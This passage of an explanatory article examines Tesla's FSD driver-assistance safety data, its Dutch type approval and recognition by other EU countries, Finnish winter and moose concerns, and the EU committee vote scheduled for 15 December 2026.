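| Type of road | FSD, North America | Human drivers, North America | Human drivers, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Arterial road | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
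| Urban collector road | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
| Local road | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

On highways, FSD's rate was 45% lower than that of North American drivers but the same as that of European drivers. On local roads, it was 40% lower than the North American rate but only 4% lower than the European rate, a difference too small to be statistically clear. Most of FSD's apparent benefit can therefore depend on which region's drivers it is compared with.

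The comparison also sets American driving with FSD against European driving without it. RDW stresses that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet data do not control for weather, road surface or light, conditions that may influence when drivers switch the system on.

Tesla's European tests avoid the problem of comparing two continents. Its engineering drivers covered 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributes to the system. By the rule of three, this rules out only collision rates above 3.8 per million miles, many times the human rates in the table. The drivers may also have prevented some crashes. On fixed routes in six cities, the system encountered features such as traffic lights, roundabouts and crosswalks more than 230,000 times without a safety-critical event. Tesla sorts these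 results by weather and time of day, which makes them more informative than the fleet data. But the routes were planned around such road features, so the system is unlikely to have encountered a moose on them.

In an article on European oversight, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an umbrella organisation for road safety bodies, cites a June 2026 Reuters report that Tesla had shown European regulators misleading safety data. RDW maintains that it validated the data independently. Without the test results, nobody outside the process can check either claim in detail.

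### Recognition by other countries and the Finnish winter

Other EU countries can recognise the Dutch approval without repeating the tests. Lithuania recognised it on 20 May, Estonia on 29 May, Denmark on 9 June with conditions, and Belgium on 10 June, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Teslan FSD-avustin hyväksytty jo viidessä EU-maassa* (2026). Slovenia, Czechia, Croatia, Slovakia and Latvia followed, according to Asianet Newsable. Finland recognised the approval on 10 November and Italy on 19 November, bringing the total to 12 countries, including the Netherlands.

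Finland took longer because Traficom examined several local problems. In June it was still asking whether a driver could regain control if the car suddenly lost grip on a slippery road. A driver whose hands are off the wheel first has to take hold of it, possibly while the system is turning it. The agency also looked at overtaking on two-way highways with limits of 60 to 100 km/h, where bends and hills can block the cameras' view. It noted that a system based on deep learning may struggle in situations it wasn't trained on.

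Traficom was positive overall. It wrote that tests and experience in other markets showed the cars coping with difficult weather, and that the system can drive without detecting lane markings, which helps when snow covers them. But the agency gave no figures for performance in snow, including animal detection.

When Finland approved Tesla's system, Traficom specialist Jukka Juhola said its design and approval had taken winter into account. He added that its operation may be limited "if the cameras become covered in snow, slush or other dirt". According to Dawn.fi's *Teslan Avustettu ajo sai luvan Suomen teille* (2026), dirty cameras can stop the system altogether. Snow also blocked the lidar in the South Korean recordings, but Tesla relies on cameras alone.

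A system that shuts off when its cameras are covered is fairly safe, provided it detects the problem early and the driver is ready to take over. A thin film of salt and slush may be more dangerous, because it reduces contrast without blocking the view completely. Degradation detection is meant to catch this, but NHTSA doubts that it works adequately in the American cars.

Traficom acted before the EU vote partly so that drivers could get to know the system before the worst of the winter. That is sensible for the drivers, but it also means that much of the public experience with the system on Finnish winter roads will come from owners of the country's roughly 6,500 suitable cars.

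Little else about winter testing is public. For several years, Traficom has allowed Tesla's own drivers to test the system in Finland, and Tesla has published videos of FSD in snow. Neither RDW's explanations nor Traficom's June assessment gives a detection distance in snow, a failure rate with dirty cameras or the number of large animals the test cars encountered. Norway's road authority announced in April that it would ask how the approval accounted for Nordic conditions, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Norway Update* (2026). Critics say the system struggles on icy roads, electrive's *EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain* (2026) reports, but the article gives no measurements of how often.

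### The vote on 15 December

An EU committee of national vehicle experts may vote on the approval on 15 December 2026. Its agenda allots 30 minutes to the subject "with possible vote", according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The 12 countries that already allow the system account for 28.6% of the population. Adding Germany, which supports EU approval, and France would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4%, so Tesla would still need at least one more country. Countries that have recognised the Dutch approval can still vote against EU approval.

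France announced on 4 December that it would vote to authorise Tesla's assisted driving system at EU level, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). It had earlier objected to the system's speed settings and driver monitoring. Sweden's reported objection also concerned speeding, not detection. In a letter of 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026).

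In response, Tesla now lets drivers set the system to exceed the speed limit by at most 10% instead of 50%, and resets this to zero whenever the car starts. Drivers must also hold the wheel above 130 km/h, according to Jakobi (2026) in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. Lower speeds help when detection is late, but none of the reported changes improves detection itself. Shortly before the meeting, the European Commission still considered further technical changes necessary (Jakobi, 2026).

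If the committee rejects the proposal, the Dutch approval lapses after six months and the national approvals based on it end too.

### Mutual recognition or local tests

Mutual recognition avoids a lot of repeated work. If all 27 authorities repeated RDW's 3,000 hours of work, they would spend 81,000 hours, much of it on the same kinds of traffic light and roundabout. Small countries may not have the staff or the test tracks. Delaying approval would also mean more crashes if the system prevents them, and Traficom sees significant potential for that.

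Recognising another country's approval works less well for hazards that the approving country lacks. The Netherlands is flat, has mild winters and has no wild moose, so even excellent tests on its public roads would reveal little about how a car handles a moose on an icy Finnish hill. The transfer experiments support this concern. Recognition also requires other countries to trust results that the public cannot read. ETSC has criticised the closed procedure and, in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, points out that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate crashes involving such systems.

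Local tests have two weaknesses. A car might drive in Lapland for a week without encountering a moose, and a clean record would then be little evidence that it can detect one. Governments could also use local requirements to protect their own carmakers. Both problems are smaller if the tests are short, staged and open to every manufacturer on the same terms.

Authorities would probably do best to recognise the common tests and add local ones for what the first country could not test. If each of the 27 authorities spent 100 hours on its own hazards, the total would be 2,700 hours, less than RDW alone has already spent. Finland could test slush on the cameras and a moose dummy at dusk, and Sweden could use the results without repeating the tests. The authorities would have to publish the detection distances, or at least share them with each other.

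These gaps could soon affect more than Tesla's cars. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that if the EU authorises the system, the Commission must start adapting the general rules for driver assistance. Traficom expects this to take around two years, after which other manufacturers could use the same exemptions. Unless the new rules include winter and animal tests, those manufacturers could also gain approval without publishing results from such tests.
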